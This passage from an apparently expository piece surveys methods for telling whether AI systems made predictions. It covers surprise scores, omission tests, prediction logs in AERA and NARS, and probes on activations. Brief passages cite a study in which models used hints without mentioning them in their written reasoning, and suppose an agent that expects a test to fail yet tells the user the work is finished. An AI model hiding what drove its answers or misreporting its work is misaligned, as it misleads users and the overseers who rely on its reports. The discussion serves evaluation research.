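A model that fails these tests has still made predictions, since a surprise score requires them. Its predictions may be wrong, too vague, or unaffected by an object that has gone out of view. Bordes and colleagues suspect that limited memory is part of the problem. V-JEPA processes only three or four seconds of video at a time, so a hidden object may drop out of its context before it matters.

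These benchmarks measure whether a model's expectations agree with physics. To find out what a system expected, right or wrong, an evaluator could instead show it several outcomes after the same beginning. The evaluator might show a robot's model the fire door shut, half open and fully open. If the half-open door produces the least surprise, it is probably closest to what the model predicted. If all three produce the same surprise, the model may have made no specific prediction about the door. The evaluator should also show the three outcomes after a beginning that gives no information about the door, because some images are easier to predict than others in any context.

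### What an average over the clip conceals

An impossible event may occupy a small part of the picture for a fraction of a second, but the usual score averages surprise over the whole picture and much of the clip. In *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, Xu and Cai (2026) marked where and when each violation became visible and calculated a second score from those areas alone. As before, they subtracted surprise at the possible clip from surprise at the impossible one, so a positive score counts as correct.

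The two scores sometimes had opposite signs. In one pair, the local score was 0.0691 but the overall score was −0.0169. This can happen because the overall score averages the differences across all 196 patches into which V-JEPA divides each picture. For example, if the violation covers six patches with a difference of 0.07 in each, and the other 190 have an average difference of −0.02, the overall score is (6 × 0.07 − 190 × 0.02)/196, or about −0.017. The model reacted correctly to the violation, but small differences in the background outweighed that reaction.

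In another pair, the overall score was 0.0007 and the local score was −0.0318. The standard test would count this pair as a success because the background made the overall score positive, even though the model was less surprised by the impossible clip at the site of the violation.

Xu and Cai found that the overall and local scores disagreed on 28.7% of 150 pairs. Some of this disagreement may be noise, because the figure comes from early in the training of a small model that had not learned the physics. At that stage, the model was right on only 44% of pairs by the overall score and 47% by the local one. Agreement between the scores was about 89% before training, fell to about 59%, and returned to about 89% by the end.

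Their comparison of finished models is more informative. On clips about whether objects move continuously, the model Su and colleagues trained scored about 80% overall but only 54% locally, so most of its apparent success came from elsewhere in the picture or clip. The larger V-JEPA model, trained on ordinary videos, scored about 68% overall and 73% locally. Choosing between the models by overall score alone would therefore have favored the wrong one.

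Measuring surprise at the exact location of a violation can still mislead. In an example from IntPhys, three models' surprise at that location was higher for the possible event than for the impossible one. Xu and Cai suggest this happened because the possible clip contained a moving object that the impossible one lacked, and movement is harder to predict than a still background. They also cite a study of infants in which gaze at particular regions revealed a sensitivity to unexpected events that total looking time did not.

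### Surprise without an earlier prediction

Even a perfect surprise score may not show that the system had expected anything. Someone who finds a goat in the lift at work will be surprised, but they probably had not predicted what would be in the lift. They can judge the goat to be out of place once they see it. Similarly, a system can store its observations and wait until an event happens to calculate how well the event fits them.

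The infants in the drawbridge experiment may have remembered the hidden box, watched the screen pass through the box's position, and noticed the conflict only then. Their surprise would still show that they remembered the box and knew something about solid objects, but not that they had expected the screen to stop.

A system that only compares each moment with the previous one can also seem to have made a prediction that failed. In *LeWorldModel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to predict the encoding of the next frame from recent frames and an agent's action. They then altered recordings of three simulated tasks: moving between two rooms, pushing a T-shaped block, and picking up a cube with a robot arm. Surprise rose sharply in all three when objects suddenly jumped to random places. It rose less when an object changed colour, and that increase was not statistically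 significant.

These results suggest that the model's predictions included where objects would be. But a program that predicted nothing and only compared each frame with the last would also react strongly to an object that jumped across the picture. An evaluator should run such a program on the same recordings and check that the model's surprise contains more information than the program's reactions. One test is to let an object move as usual and then freeze it. The frame-comparing program would react less than before, while a model that had predicted further movement should react more.

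The weak response to colour doesn't show that the model expected the colour to change. The model may hardly encode colour at all, in which case it has no prediction about colour to violate. Two other models in the study, PLDM and DINO-WM, reacted to both kinds of change in the first two environments, so a lack of surprise can depend on how a model encodes pictures.

With V-JEPA, the order of events is clearer. Its predictor receives only the context, so its output cannot depend on later frames. The output is a real prediction, but the evaluator caused the model to make it. V-JEPA was trained to fill in masked parts of videos, usually with frames from both before and after the missing moment available, and it predicts the future only when someone hides the later frames. The surprise score therefore shows what V-JEPA predicts when an evaluator uses it as a forecaster, but not that a robot containing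 V-JEPA would have made the same prediction on its own.

Some systems make a prediction and then work out an explanation afterwards. In *X-VoE*, Dai, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue that benchmarks should test explanation as well as prediction, because people often show surprise only when they learn the outcome of a hidden event. In one of their scenarios, a wall already hides part of the ground when two cubes fall behind it. The wall then rises to reveal three cubes. An observer might have expected two, but the third could have been there from the start. That explanation would be ruled out if the observer had seen empty ground before the wall came down.

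Dai and colleagues also built a model, XPL, that infers the positions of hidden objects and then checks whether the inferred objects move as they should. The inference step has access to the whole clip, so if three cubes are visible at the end, XPL can infer that one was behind the wall at the beginning and use that in its "predictions" for the middle of the clip. A low surprise score could then mean either that XPL had expected three cubes or that it had explained them afterwards. To find out which, an evaluator would have to stop the clip before the wall rises and record what the model predicts from the frames so far.

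### When nothing happens

In an omission test, the evaluator leads the system to expect something at a particular time, makes sure that nothing happens then, and checks whether the system responds anyway. A response at that time is stronger evidence of an earlier expectation than a response to an actual event, because no new event could have triggered it.

The best-known example comes from *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (1997), in which Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague described the activity of dopamine neurons in monkeys that received drops of juice. In some trials, the monkeys had learned that a signal came a fixed time before the juice.

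| Situation | When the signal comes | When the juice comes or is due |
|---|---|---|
| Juice without a signal | No signal | Burst of activity |
| Learned signal, then juice | Burst of activity | Little change |
| Learned signal, no juice | Burst of activity | Activity falls below its usual level |

Schultz, Dayan and Montague explained this pattern with a prediction error from reinforcement learning. In simplified form, the error at the time of the juice is the reward received minus the reward expected. If a drop of juice is worth 1, unexpected juice gives 1 − 0 = 1, expected juice gives 1 − 1 = 0, and missing juice gives 0 − 1 = −1. The dip in activity corresponds to the negative error. The dip came at about the time the juice was due, so the brain must have carried some information about timing forward from the signal.

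The dip shows when the monkey expected a reward and roughly how much, but not that it expected juice in particular. A different drink that the monkey liked equally well might have prevented the dip. To find out whether the monkey expected juice, an experimenter would need to swap the drinks and look for a response elsewhere in the brain or in the monkey's behaviour.

An evaluator could use the adding circuit to test an AI system by preventing an expected event. Suppose the system sends its signal at step 5, which would normally make the output X become 1 at step 9, but the evaluator has secretly disconnected X, so it stays at 0. If the system starts to inspect the wiring just after step 9, it probably expected a delay of 4 steps; if it starts just after step 7, it probably expected a delay of 2. A system that inspects the wiring at regular intervals either had no such expectation or did not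 reveal it.

A simple timer could also produce this response by starting an inspection whenever X is still 0 four steps after the signal. To rule this out, the evaluator could let the system practise with a circuit that has a delay of six steps, then repeat the test. A fixed timer would still start the inspection after four steps, while a system that had learned the new delay would wait for six.

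Omission tests are harder to run on language-model agents, because such an agent usually acts only when it receives input. If it runs a command that prints nothing, it still receives a message that the command has finished, and it may decide only then that there should have been output. A cleaner test would let the agent check a clock and do other work while it waits for a result that never comes. The evaluator could then see when the agent first checks for the result, and whether that time changes with how long earlier results took.

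### Checking and replanning

When evaluators cannot see inside an agent, they can look for behaviour that often follows surprise, such as repeating a measurement, reopening a file, rerunning a command or abandoning a plan. But many agents do these things for other reasons. A coding agent may have learned to rerun any test that fails, even one it expected to fail.

To rule out such habits, the evaluator can vary the agent's expectation and the result separately. Suppose an agent is about to run a test on a program. The evaluator gives it good reason to expect a pass in half the trials and a failure in the other half, and also controls the actual result. The table shows when three kinds of agent would check the result.

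| Reason to expect | Result | Checks when surprised | Always checks failures | Always checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | No | No | Yes |
| Pass | Fail | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fail | Pass | Yes | No | Yes |
| Fail | Fail | No | Yes | Yes |

The most useful trials are those where the agent has reason to expect a failure but the test passes. An agent that checks only failures would carry on, whereas a surprised agent should investigate why the test passed. As in the earlier tests, the agent's goal must also make checking worthwhile.

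Even this pattern doesn't prove that the agent made a prediction before it ran the test. The reasons for expecting a failure are usually still in its context when the result arrives, so it can compare the two at that point. An agent that calls a result "unexpected" may also have formed that opinion after reading the result, and language models are trained on many examples of the word in people's writing about failed tests. An action taken before the result is better evidence. If the agent prepares a fix for the failure before it runs the test, and then checks the result when the test passes, the two actions together suggest that it had expected a failure.

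Replanning is a sign of surprise only if the agent would otherwise have kept its plan. LeWorldModel's planner carries out all 25 time steps of each plan and then plans again from what it sees, whether or not anything unexpected has happened, so a new plan is not evidence of surprise. But the planner also computes an expected encoding for each of the plan's five stages, and an evaluator who saved those encodings could compare them with what the agent then observed.

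## Records in which predictions are written down

Bieger and colleagues proposed reading a system's trace, which is easiest when the system writes down its predictions in readable form as it works. An evaluator can then look up what the system expected instead of inferring it from a choice or a surprised reaction. The record still needs careful reading, because it may include events the system did not expect and leave out some that it did.

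### How AERA stores a prediction

AERA is the learning system that Thórisson and colleagues built on their theory of understanding. They call its knowledge "self-disclosing", because its models refer directly to things the system can observe. *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues, 2013) explains that AERA turns everything it observes into a "fact", which has some content, a time interval in which it holds, and a likelihood between 0 and 1. A prediction is a fact about a future fact, so it already specifies the variable, the value and the time.

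Predictions come from models, each of which links a cause to an effect. Suppose a hospital robot runs on AERA and has learned that when it is 17:50 on a weekday, the fire door shuts at about 18:00. AERA would use this model as follows:

1. At 17:50 on a Tuesday, the robot's clock matches the cause.
2. AERA stores a prediction that the door will be shut between 17:59 and 18:01. It also stores an entry that names the model, the observation that triggered it and the resulting prediction.
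3. It starts a monitor, a small program that collects evidence for and against the prediction.
4. At 18:01, the system records a success or a failure. If the evidence conflicts, the item with the highest likelihood decides. If there is no evidence either way, AERA records a failure.

The result changes the model's reliability, which is the number of correct predictions divided by one more than the total number of predictions. A model that has been right eight times out of nine has a reliability of 8/10, or 0.8. If the door stays open this time, the reliability falls to 8/11, or 0.73. If the door shuts, it rises to 9/11, or 0.82.

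When several models form a chain, AERA multiplies their reliabilities to get the likelihood of the final prediction. If a second model, with a reliability of 0.75, predicts that the corridor lights will go off two minutes after the door shuts, the likelihood of the lights going off is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. If the door prediction fails, AERA also cancels the prediction about the lights, so some entries may have no outcome.

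These likelihoods depend on how many times a model has been tested as well as how often it was right, so they are not ordinary probabilities. A model that was right on its only prediction has a reliability of 1/2, almost the same as the 50/101 of a model that was right 50 times out of 100. An evaluator who finds a likelihood of 0.5 therefore needs the underlying counts to tell whether AERA has few observations of the event or many that show it to be unpredictable.

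#### Failed models and silent predictions

When a model's reliability falls below a threshold, AERA keeps running it and checking its predictions, but other models can no longer use them. If the model improves, other models can use its predictions again. If its reliability falls below a second, lower threshold, AERA deletes it.

AERA can also keep a model but restrict when it applies. In Nivel and colleagues' example, a system begins with the model that any bus will take it to Reykjavik University. Two yellow buses on line 19 take it there, but yellow buses on lines 14 and 15 do not. The system forms a condition from the successes that favours any yellow bus on line 19, whatever its number plate. It then uses the failures to form a condition against all yellow buses except those on line 19.

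If another line 14 bus arrives, the original model still predicts that it will go to the university, although the model's conditions are not met. AERA makes this prediction in "silent mode", hidden from its other programs, to find out whether the conditions were wrong. The silent prediction cannot influence what the system does, much as the logging robot's forecast never reached its navigation software. But anyone who searched the system's memory for predictions might conclude that it expected the bus to reach the university.

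AERA stores goals in the same format as predictions, so an entry about an open door may be a goal rather than a prediction. Facts expire at the end of their time intervals, so an evaluator should copy them while the system is running. AERA also never has enough time to process everything, so it ranks its tasks by their value to its current goals and drops some of them. It may therefore hold a model that implies an event without ever predicting that event.

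The same shortage of time can cause a correct prediction to be recorded as a failure. If the door shuts but AERA drops the task of processing that observation, the monitor finds no evidence of the event and records that the door did not shut. Nivel and colleagues therefore attach a likelihood to such conclusions, because the system may have missed the event.

AERA's learning also leaves signs of what the system failed to predict. AERA looks for new models when a prediction fails or when it reaches a goal it had not predicted it would reach. A new model that appears just after an event is evidence that AERA's existing models did not predict the event.

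### How NARS treats an event that does not come

NARS, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System, is a family of programs designed to reason with limited knowledge and computing power. One version, OpenNARS for Applications, stores links of the form "A predicts B". It also stores the average time between A and B, so it can work out when to expect B after it observes A.

Hammer (2022), in *Reasoning-Learning Systems Based on Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System Theory*, explains how the program measures support for a link. Let w⁺ be the evidence for it, w⁻ the evidence against it, and w the total. The program calculates two numbers:

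- Frequency: f = w⁺/w
- Confidence: c = w/(w + 1)

After one success in one attempt, the frequency is 1 and the confidence is 0.5. After 50 successes in 100 attempts, the frequency is 0.5 and the confidence is 0.99. The record distinguishes these two cases, which AERA's reliability score does not. To make a decision, the program combines the two numbers into an "expectation", c(f − ½) + ½, which is 0.75 in the first case and 0.5 in the second.

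Evidence against a link is harder to collect, because the program has to decide when B has failed to arrive. Hammer notes that the waiting time would ideally depend on how long B has taken before and how much that varied, but such estimates can go wrong. In *‘OpenNARS for Applications’*, Hammer and Lofthouse avoid a deadline with a method they call "Assumption of Failure". As soon as A occurs, the program adds a little evidence against the link. If B then arrives, the program adds enough evidence in favour to outweigh it.

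Suppose a robot has learned that the fire door shuts after the caretaker arrives, with nine units of evidence for the link and one against. Its expectation is 0.864. Each arrival adds 0.1 units against the link, and each closing of the door adds one unit in favour. When the caretaker arrives, the expectation drops to 0.856. If the door then shuts, it rises to 0.868. If the door stays open, it remains at 0.856. With these amounts, the expectation could never rise above about 0.91 even if the door shut every time, because each arrival would still add evidence against the link.

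OpenNARS for Applications doesn't need to set a deadline for a prediction, but this makes its record harder to score. AERA marks a prediction as failed at a particular moment, while OpenNARS for Applications reduces its support for a link before anyone knows whether the prediction has failed. An evaluator who wants a list of failures therefore has to choose a time limit for each event.

The developers have not settled the question either. In *Reasoning about succession*, a discussion with Pei Wang, the originator of NARS, Hammer (2025) writes that deciding when an expected event is "too late" is arbitrary without numerical timing. He tried a simpler rule, in which the link from A to B gains support if B comes immediately after A and loses support if anything else comes first. Hammer reports that a prototype using this rule could memorise sentences fed to it one piece at a time and complete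 them from their beginnings. He considers the rule suitable for restricted areas such as language but not for sensors, which often report unrelated events in between.

The three methods would judge the caretaker and the door differently:

| After the caretaker arrives | AERA | OpenNARS for Applications | Next-event rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The door shuts on time, with nothing in between | Success | Support rises | Support rises |
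| A phone rings, then the door shuts on time | Success | Support rises | Support falls |
| The door shuts after the deadline | Failure | Some support, but less for a longer delay | Depends on whether anything else happened first |
| The door never shuts | Failure at the deadline | The small penalty remains | Support falls at the next event |

Wang also points out that the next-event rule depends on how the system divides its experience into events. If it observes A, B and C but perceives B and C as a single event, the next event after A is no longer B. Two systems could therefore watch the same events and make the same prediction, yet one could record it as correct and the other as wrong.

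### Scoring a log

Once an evaluator has chosen time limits, they can compare the predictions with what happened. The system's own log is not enough, because it may not contain the events that the system failed to predict. Suppose a hospital robot wrote the first three columns of this invented log, and sensors in the building supplied the fourth:

| Predicted event | Time window | Confidence | Outcome |
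|---|---|---|---|
| Fire door shuts | 17:59–18:01 | 0.9 | Shut at 18:00 |
| Somebody comes round the corner | 18:03–18:04 | 0.6 | Nobody came |
| Lift arrives | 18:05–18:06 | 0.8 | Arrived at 18:05 |
| Nurse opens the ward door | 18:08–18:09 | 0.7 | Opened at 18:11 |
| Trolley blocks the corridor | 18:12–18:14 | 0.2 | Blocked at 18:13 |

The sensors also recorded an alarm at 18:10 that is missing from the log. So five events took place: the fire door shut, the lift arrived, the ward door opened, a trolley blocked the corridor and the alarm went off.

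A hit is a predicted event that happens within its window, a false alarm is a predicted event that does not, and a missed event is one that happens without a matching prediction. If the evaluator counts only entries with a confidence above 0.5, the robot made four predictions. The fire door and the lift are hits, and the person at the corner is a false alarm. The ward door is both a false alarm and a missed event, because it opened outside its window. The trolley and the alarm are also missed events. Half of the robot's predictions were correct, and it predicted two of the five events.

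These results depend on the scoring rules:

| Rule | Hits | False alarms | Missed events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence above 0.5, exact windows | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Confidence above 0.5, two minutes' grace | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Every entry, exact windows | 3 | 2 | 2 |

The evaluator should therefore fix the rules before looking at the outcomes.

Another way to score the log is the Brier score, the average squared difference between each confidence value and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened in its window and 0 if it did not. For the five entries, it is (0.01 + 0.36 + 0.04 + 0.49 + 0.64)/5, or about 0.31. Lower scores are better, and a robot that gave every event a confidence of 0.5 would have scored 0.25. Five entries are too few to show that this robot's confidence values are poor in general. The score also makes sense only if the values are meant as probabilities, which AERA's are not.

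A correct prediction can be too easy to be informative. If a fire door shuts at six every weekday, a rule that always predicts six o'clock will do as well as a robot that predicts the closing correctly. The evaluator can compare the robot's score with the rule's score on the same events. Each entry should also include the time the system wrote it, since a system that adds entries after an event can get a perfect score without predicting anything.

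### Futures that a planner considers but does not expect

A planner may examine thousands of possible futures before it acts, most of them for comparison. The most serious mistake in reading these records is to treat every recorded future as a prediction.

Suppose a robot can deliver a parcel by the corridor or through the courtyard. It calculates that the corridor takes two minutes if the fire door is open and eight if the door is shut, because it would have to turn back. The courtyard takes four minutes if it is clear and nine if a van is in the way. Its search tree has four branches:

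| Branch | Probability if the robot goes that way | Time | Probability once it has chosen the courtyard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, door open | 0.2 | 2 minutes | 0 |
| Corridor, door shut | 0.8 | 8 minutes | 0 |
| Courtyard, clear | 0.9 | 4 minutes | 0.9 |
| Courtyard, van in the way | 0.1 | 9 minutes | 0.1 |

The corridor takes an average of 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 minutes, and the courtyard 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 9 = 4.5 minutes, so the robot chooses the courtyard and expects it to be clear. Its records also include a future in which it stops in front of a shut door, but it does not expect that to happen.

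An evaluator can find the expected branch in three steps:

1. Find the action that the system chose, and remove every branch that begins with a different action.
2. Wherever the system would choose again later, keep only the action that it planned to take.
3. Wherever the outcome depends on the world, keep all the possibilities and multiply their probabilities along each branch.

The removed branches may still contain predictions. The robot's route does not affect whether the door is shut, so the 0.8 on the corridor branch is a real forecast about the door, and it explains why the robot avoided the corridor. The robot's arrival at a shut door is different because it depends on a choice the robot did not make. For each event on a removed branch, the evaluator should ask whether the system's own action would affect it.

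A chess program that retreats a bishop after examining an attack on it may have predicted that attack only for the case in which the bishop stayed where it was. The opponent's replies in a program's record are also hard to read as predictions, because many chess programs assume that the opponent will make the reply that is worst for the program. If such a program's main line contains a brilliant reply, the program has prepared for that reply but may not have predicted whether this opponent will find it.

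Before AERA commits to a goal, it tries out possible steps towards it and marks the resulting predictions as simulations in its record. It does not start monitors for these predictions, because no actual event could confirm them. If it finds that a step would cause a more important goal to fail, it drops the step. An evaluator can use the marks to exclude simulated predictions when scoring AERA's forecasts, and to find what the system predicted would have happened if it had acted differently.

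### MuZero's unreadable futures

The search tree above was easy to read because each branch named an event. MuZero, the game-playing program that failed the local-change adaptation tests, does not record futures this way. For each sequence of moves it considers, its learned model predicts the reward at each step, the value of the resulting situation and the moves that are likely to be good there. The model represents each step with an internal state, which is a list of numbers. Training shapes these states to make the predictions accurate, but does not require them to correspond to positions on a board or pictures on a screen.

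A log of MuZero's search might therefore show that the program predicted rewards of 0, 0 and 1 for a sequence of three moves. An evaluator could conclude that it expected a point on the third move. If only one event in the game earns a point, such as picking up a key, the evaluator can also tell that the program expected that event. If several events earn a point, the evaluator can't tell from the log which one it expected, much as the dip in the monkeys' dopamine activity showed that a reward was missing but not that the reward was juice.

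In chess or Go, the evaluator can replay the moves MuZero considered on a real board and see which position they lead to. But that position comes from the rules of the game, and MuZero's internal state may have left out much of it. Replaying moves is less helpful in a video game, because the screen also depends on what other characters do. MuZero's predictions about those characters may be present only in its internal states, and reading them would require the methods for decoding activations.

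### Reconstructing a crash from a driving system's logs

Driving systems have to predict where other road users will go. If a system logs these predictions, investigators can read what it predicted at each moment before a crash.

In March 2018, an Uber test vehicle in self-driving mode struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board used the system's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash. Its account shows, second by second, how the system classified the pedestrian and what path it predicted for her.

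These two kinds of entry help distinguish three failures that look the same to an observer at the roadside, because the car drives on in each case. If the system never detects a pedestrian, it has no entry for her. If it detects her but predicts that she will stay at the roadside, her entry contains the wrong path. If it predicts that she will cross in front of the car and still does not brake, the prediction was right but the system failed to act on it. In Tempe, the system had detected the pedestrian but did not correctly predict her path in time to avoid her.

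The reconstruction was possible because the system had separate stages for recognising objects and predicting their movements, and it kept the output of each. A single neural network that converts camera images directly into steering commands need not produce a classification or a predicted path. Engineers could train it to output these as well, but investigators would then have to check whether those outputs affected the steering.

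### The action logs of language-model agents

Agents based on language models keep a different kind of record, a log that typically contains their commands, the results and some of the text they wrote along the way. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for turning such logs into explanations. The method was not designed to find predictions, but it separates the assumptions behind an agent's actions from what the log supports.

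The method divides the user's goal into separate requirements. At each step, it asks three questions about every requirement:

- Does the agent's next relevant action treat the requirement as settled?
- Does anything that the agent wrote support it?
- Does anything that came back from the environment support it?

A language model proposes answers to these questions, and an ordinary program rejects any "yes" without a valid reference to a specific place in the log.

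Suppose a user asks an agent to book a meeting room with a projector, and the agent books room 12. If the booking system listed a projector in that room, the agent had outside evidence for its choice. If the agent had only written "room 12 should have a projector", it acted on its own written expectation. If the log contains neither, Vineis and colleagues would record a mismatch, because the agent acted as if the room had a projector and the log contains no reason to think so.

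A mismatch of this kind may point to an unstated prediction, but the agent may equally have forgotten about the projector or booked room 12 out of habit. The evaluator cannot tell which from the log alone, but could rerun the task with a room that the agent has reason to think lacks a projector. If the agent books it anyway, it was probably not relying on an expectation about projectors.

Vineis and colleagues tested their method on two benchmarks and three types of agent. The method's structured reports were much more faithful to the logs than reports from a language model that was simply given the log and asked to explain it. The paper also cites TRAIL, a 2025 benchmark on which leading models were unreliable at identifying agents' failures from their logs, so evaluators cannot assume that a language model will find the relevant entries unaided. Even a report that is completely faithful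 to a log can be wrong about the agent, because the agent may have written down one expectation and acted on another.

### Written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text is a trace if the model writes it as part of its work and not as a message to the evaluator. It can contain explicit predictions. For example, before a test runs, the model might write "the second test will probably fail because the file is missing".

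A model may consider a future without expecting it. A model that writes "if the test fails, I'll restore the old version" has considered a failure but has not said how likely it is. Models also often write down one possibility and reject it a few lines later. Counting how often the reasoning mentions a failure would therefore mix failures the model expected with failures it only considered or rejected. The evaluator should look for the last statement about the event before the model acts, and check whether the action fits it. If the model writes that it expects the test to fail but still tells the user that the work is finished, the written expectation may not have guided the action.

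The text may also leave out things that influenced the model. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic studied this in 2025 by adding hints to questions. If a model switched to the answer a hint suggested, it had probably used the hint, and the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned it. The models often used hints without mentioning them. Vineis and colleagues cite a similar concern from 2026, that showing users a model's written reasoning can create an illusion of explainability.

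The hint experiments concern the reasons for an answer, but an evaluator could adapt them to predictions. For example, an agent that is about to run a test on a program might have read a file containing a note that the test server is down. The evaluator removes the note in half the runs. If the agent prepares for a failure much more often when the note is there, the note has probably led it to expect one. The evaluator can then count how often the agent's reasoning mentions the expected failure in the runs where it prepared for one. In a few of those runs, the reasoning won't mention it because the agent would have prepared anyway, so the evaluator needs the runs without the note for comparison.

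### When the record contains no expectation

That count also shows how much an evaluator can conclude when the reasoning does not mention an event. Suppose a model writes down a failure in 30% of cases where it expects one and in 2% of cases where it does not. If the reasoning mentions a failure, the likelihood ratio is 0.30/0.02, or 15 to 1 in favour of the model having expected it. If the reasoning does not mention one, the ratio is 0.98/0.70, or only 1.4 to 1 against. An evaluator who began with even odds would still put the probability that the model expected a failure at about 42%.

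A system designed to record all its predictions gives a different result. Suppose it writes down 99% of the events it expects and still writes down 2% of those it doesn't. A missing entry is then 98 times as likely if the system did not expect the event as if it did, and the probability that it expected the event falls to about 1%. A missing entry is therefore informative only if the evaluator knows how complete the record is. With AERA, that means checking whether the system dropped the relevant task, whether the entry expired before anyone copied it, and whether the evaluator searched the silent predictions.

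A written prediction shows that the system represented the event, and a reliable timestamp shows that it did so beforehand. But the prediction may have had no effect on what the system did, as with the logging robot's forecast. One easy check for language models is to stop the reasoning just after the sentence that states the prediction, replace that sentence with the opposite prediction, and let the model continue. If the model acts differently, the written prediction can influence its action. If it acts as before, it may have ignored the sentence, or it may have worked out the original prediction again without writing it down.

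## Decoding predictions from a neural network's activations

Most neural networks don't store their predictions in a readable form, so an evaluator has to look for them in the activations, which may be thousands of unlabelled numbers. The usual tool is a decoder, often called a probe, which is a small model trained to estimate a particular quantity from the activations.

Suppose a neural network drives the hospital robot. An evaluator wants to know whether its activations at 17:50 specify the position of the fire door at 18:00. The evaluator would train a decoder as follows:

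1. Run the robot on many evenings and copy the activations of one layer (one stage of the network's computation) at 17:50. This is time t.
2. Label each copy with the door's position ten minutes later, at time t + k.
3. Divide the evenings into three groups, for training, tuning and testing.
4. Fit the decoder to the training evenings by adjusting its weights until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible.
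5. Use the tuning evenings to choose the layer and the decoder's settings, then measure its accuracy on the test evenings.

The simplest decoders are linear. A linear decoder multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and converts the total z into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−z)). For a layer with only two activations, 1.2 and 0.4, weights of 2 and −1 and a constant of 0 would give a z of 2 and an 88% probability of a shut door.

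All the activations from one evening must stay in the same group, because those from 17:50 and 17:51 are probably very similar. A decoder trained on one and tested on the other could succeed just by recognising the evening.

A decoder's labels record what happened, which may differ from what the network predicted. The two are the same if the network always predicts correctly. But a decoder can match the labels even when the network made no prediction.

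### When the decoder makes the prediction

Imagine a buffer, a simple memory that stores the last two positions of a rolling ball and does nothing else. The ball was 3.0 metres along a track one step ago and is now at 3.5 metres. If its speed is constant, its next position is:

x(t+1) = x(t) + [x(t) − x(t−1)] = 2x(t) − x(t−1) = 4.0

A linear decoder can learn the weights 2 and −1 from examples and then output the next position perfectly. It can also output later positions, because the position k steps later is (k + 1)x(t) − k·x(t−1). Five steps later, for example, the ball will be at 6 × 3.5 − 5 × 3.0 = 6.0 metres.

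The decoder, not the buffer, made the prediction, using a rule it learned from the labels. The buffer would contain the same two numbers even if the ball were about to hit a wall.

The same can happen with any network, because activations that preserve the input also preserve any information it contains about the future. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) points out that if an encoding loses no information about the input, a powerful enough decoder with enough training data can learn any task from it.

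A network computes its activations from its inputs, so the activations can't contain more information about a future event than the inputs do. The network can only make that information easier to read. Evidence of a prediction therefore has to come from comparisons.

### Comparing activations with inputs

An input baseline is a second decoder trained on the system's inputs instead of its activations, with the same labels, and tested on the same runs. In the ball example, it would do exactly as well as the decoder that reads the buffer, so the evaluator would have no reason to conclude that the buffer contains a prediction.

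However, a network that did compute the ball's next position would also only match the baseline, because the calculation is so easy. The evaluator needs an event that the decoder can't compute by itself. If the ball bounces off several walls, no weighted sum of its last two positions will reliably give its position ten steps later. A linear decoder that reads this position from a network's activations must be using computation the network has already done.

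In August 2026, researchers used an input baseline to test whether a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, tracked an account's current state, such as "logged in" or "locked". The model processed about 4,000 invented records of software agents using an account. An agent could write only after logging in, three failed logins locked the account, and logging out reset the count of failures. The records never named the account's state, so the model could infer it only from the events.

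A linear decoder given the model's activations identified the correct one of six states 88.6% of the time. A decoder given only the transcript was right 76.9% of the time, and always guessing the most common state would have been right 20% of the time. The transcript alone therefore accounted for most of the improvement over guessing, and the activations added 11.7 percentage points.

The text baseline used only the words and how often they appeared, so it could not tell a login followed by a logout from the reverse. In cases where the order of events determined the state, its score fell to 53%, while the decoder that read the activations scored 80.8%. No method that ignored order could have scored more than 60.4% on these cases. The model had evidently processed the order, although a baseline that also used order might have scored closer to the decoder.

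This experiment is about a present state, not a forecast. The state determines whether the next login attempt would be allowed, but the decoder does not show that the model had worked that out.

Decoding from activations is not always more accurate than classifying the text. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) describes decoders that sorted passages of models' written reasoning by the kind of step they contained. Decoders that used activations outperformed the best text-only classifier overall in three models. But on one measure, a text-only classifier was slightly better at identifying passages that split a problem into parts, because models tend to use stock phrases for this.

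### Limited decoders and scrambled labels

The more powerful a decoder is, the more of a task it can learn itself instead of relying on what the network has learned. Hewitt and Liang measured this by comparing decoders' scores on two tasks. They first trained decoders to identify each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They then assigned every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and trained the decoders again. What ELMo had learned about language was no help with these random labels, so a decoder could learn them only by memorising which label went with which word. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between a decoder's scores on the two tasks its selectivity.

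| Decoder | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three decoders did almost equally well on the real task, but the largest one could also memorise nearly everything, so its success is much weaker evidence about ELMo. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on AI internals, still presents this test as a way to check decoders.

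To test for predictions in a network's activations, an evaluator can shuffle the outcome labels among runs, preferably keeping each run's labels together because successive moments are related. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports this kind of control on networks that track whether a running count is odd or even. The decoders were almost perfect with the real labels, but averaged between 49.8% and 50.2% accuracy, no better than guessing, when the labels of whole sequences were shuffled.

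The evaluator should also check for shortcuts. If the fire door is usually open at 17:30 and shut at 18:30, a decoder can do well by reading only the time of day from the activations. To test for this, the evaluator can shuffle the outcomes among moments with the same clock time. A decoder that reads only the time would do just as well on the shuffled outcomes.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes such a control. Its decoders learned to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would produce the right answer when transplanted into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning did so more often, so position alone helped predict success. The control therefore shuffled the labels among activations from the same position. All 50 main decoders did better with the real labels, so they had learned more than position.

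Training a decoder on scrambled labels can reveal that it memorises its answers, but not that it calculates them, so this control does not solve the buffer problem. A linear decoder that reads two positions from the buffer could learn almost nothing from scrambled labels, and would therefore count as highly selective, even though the buffer predicts nothing.

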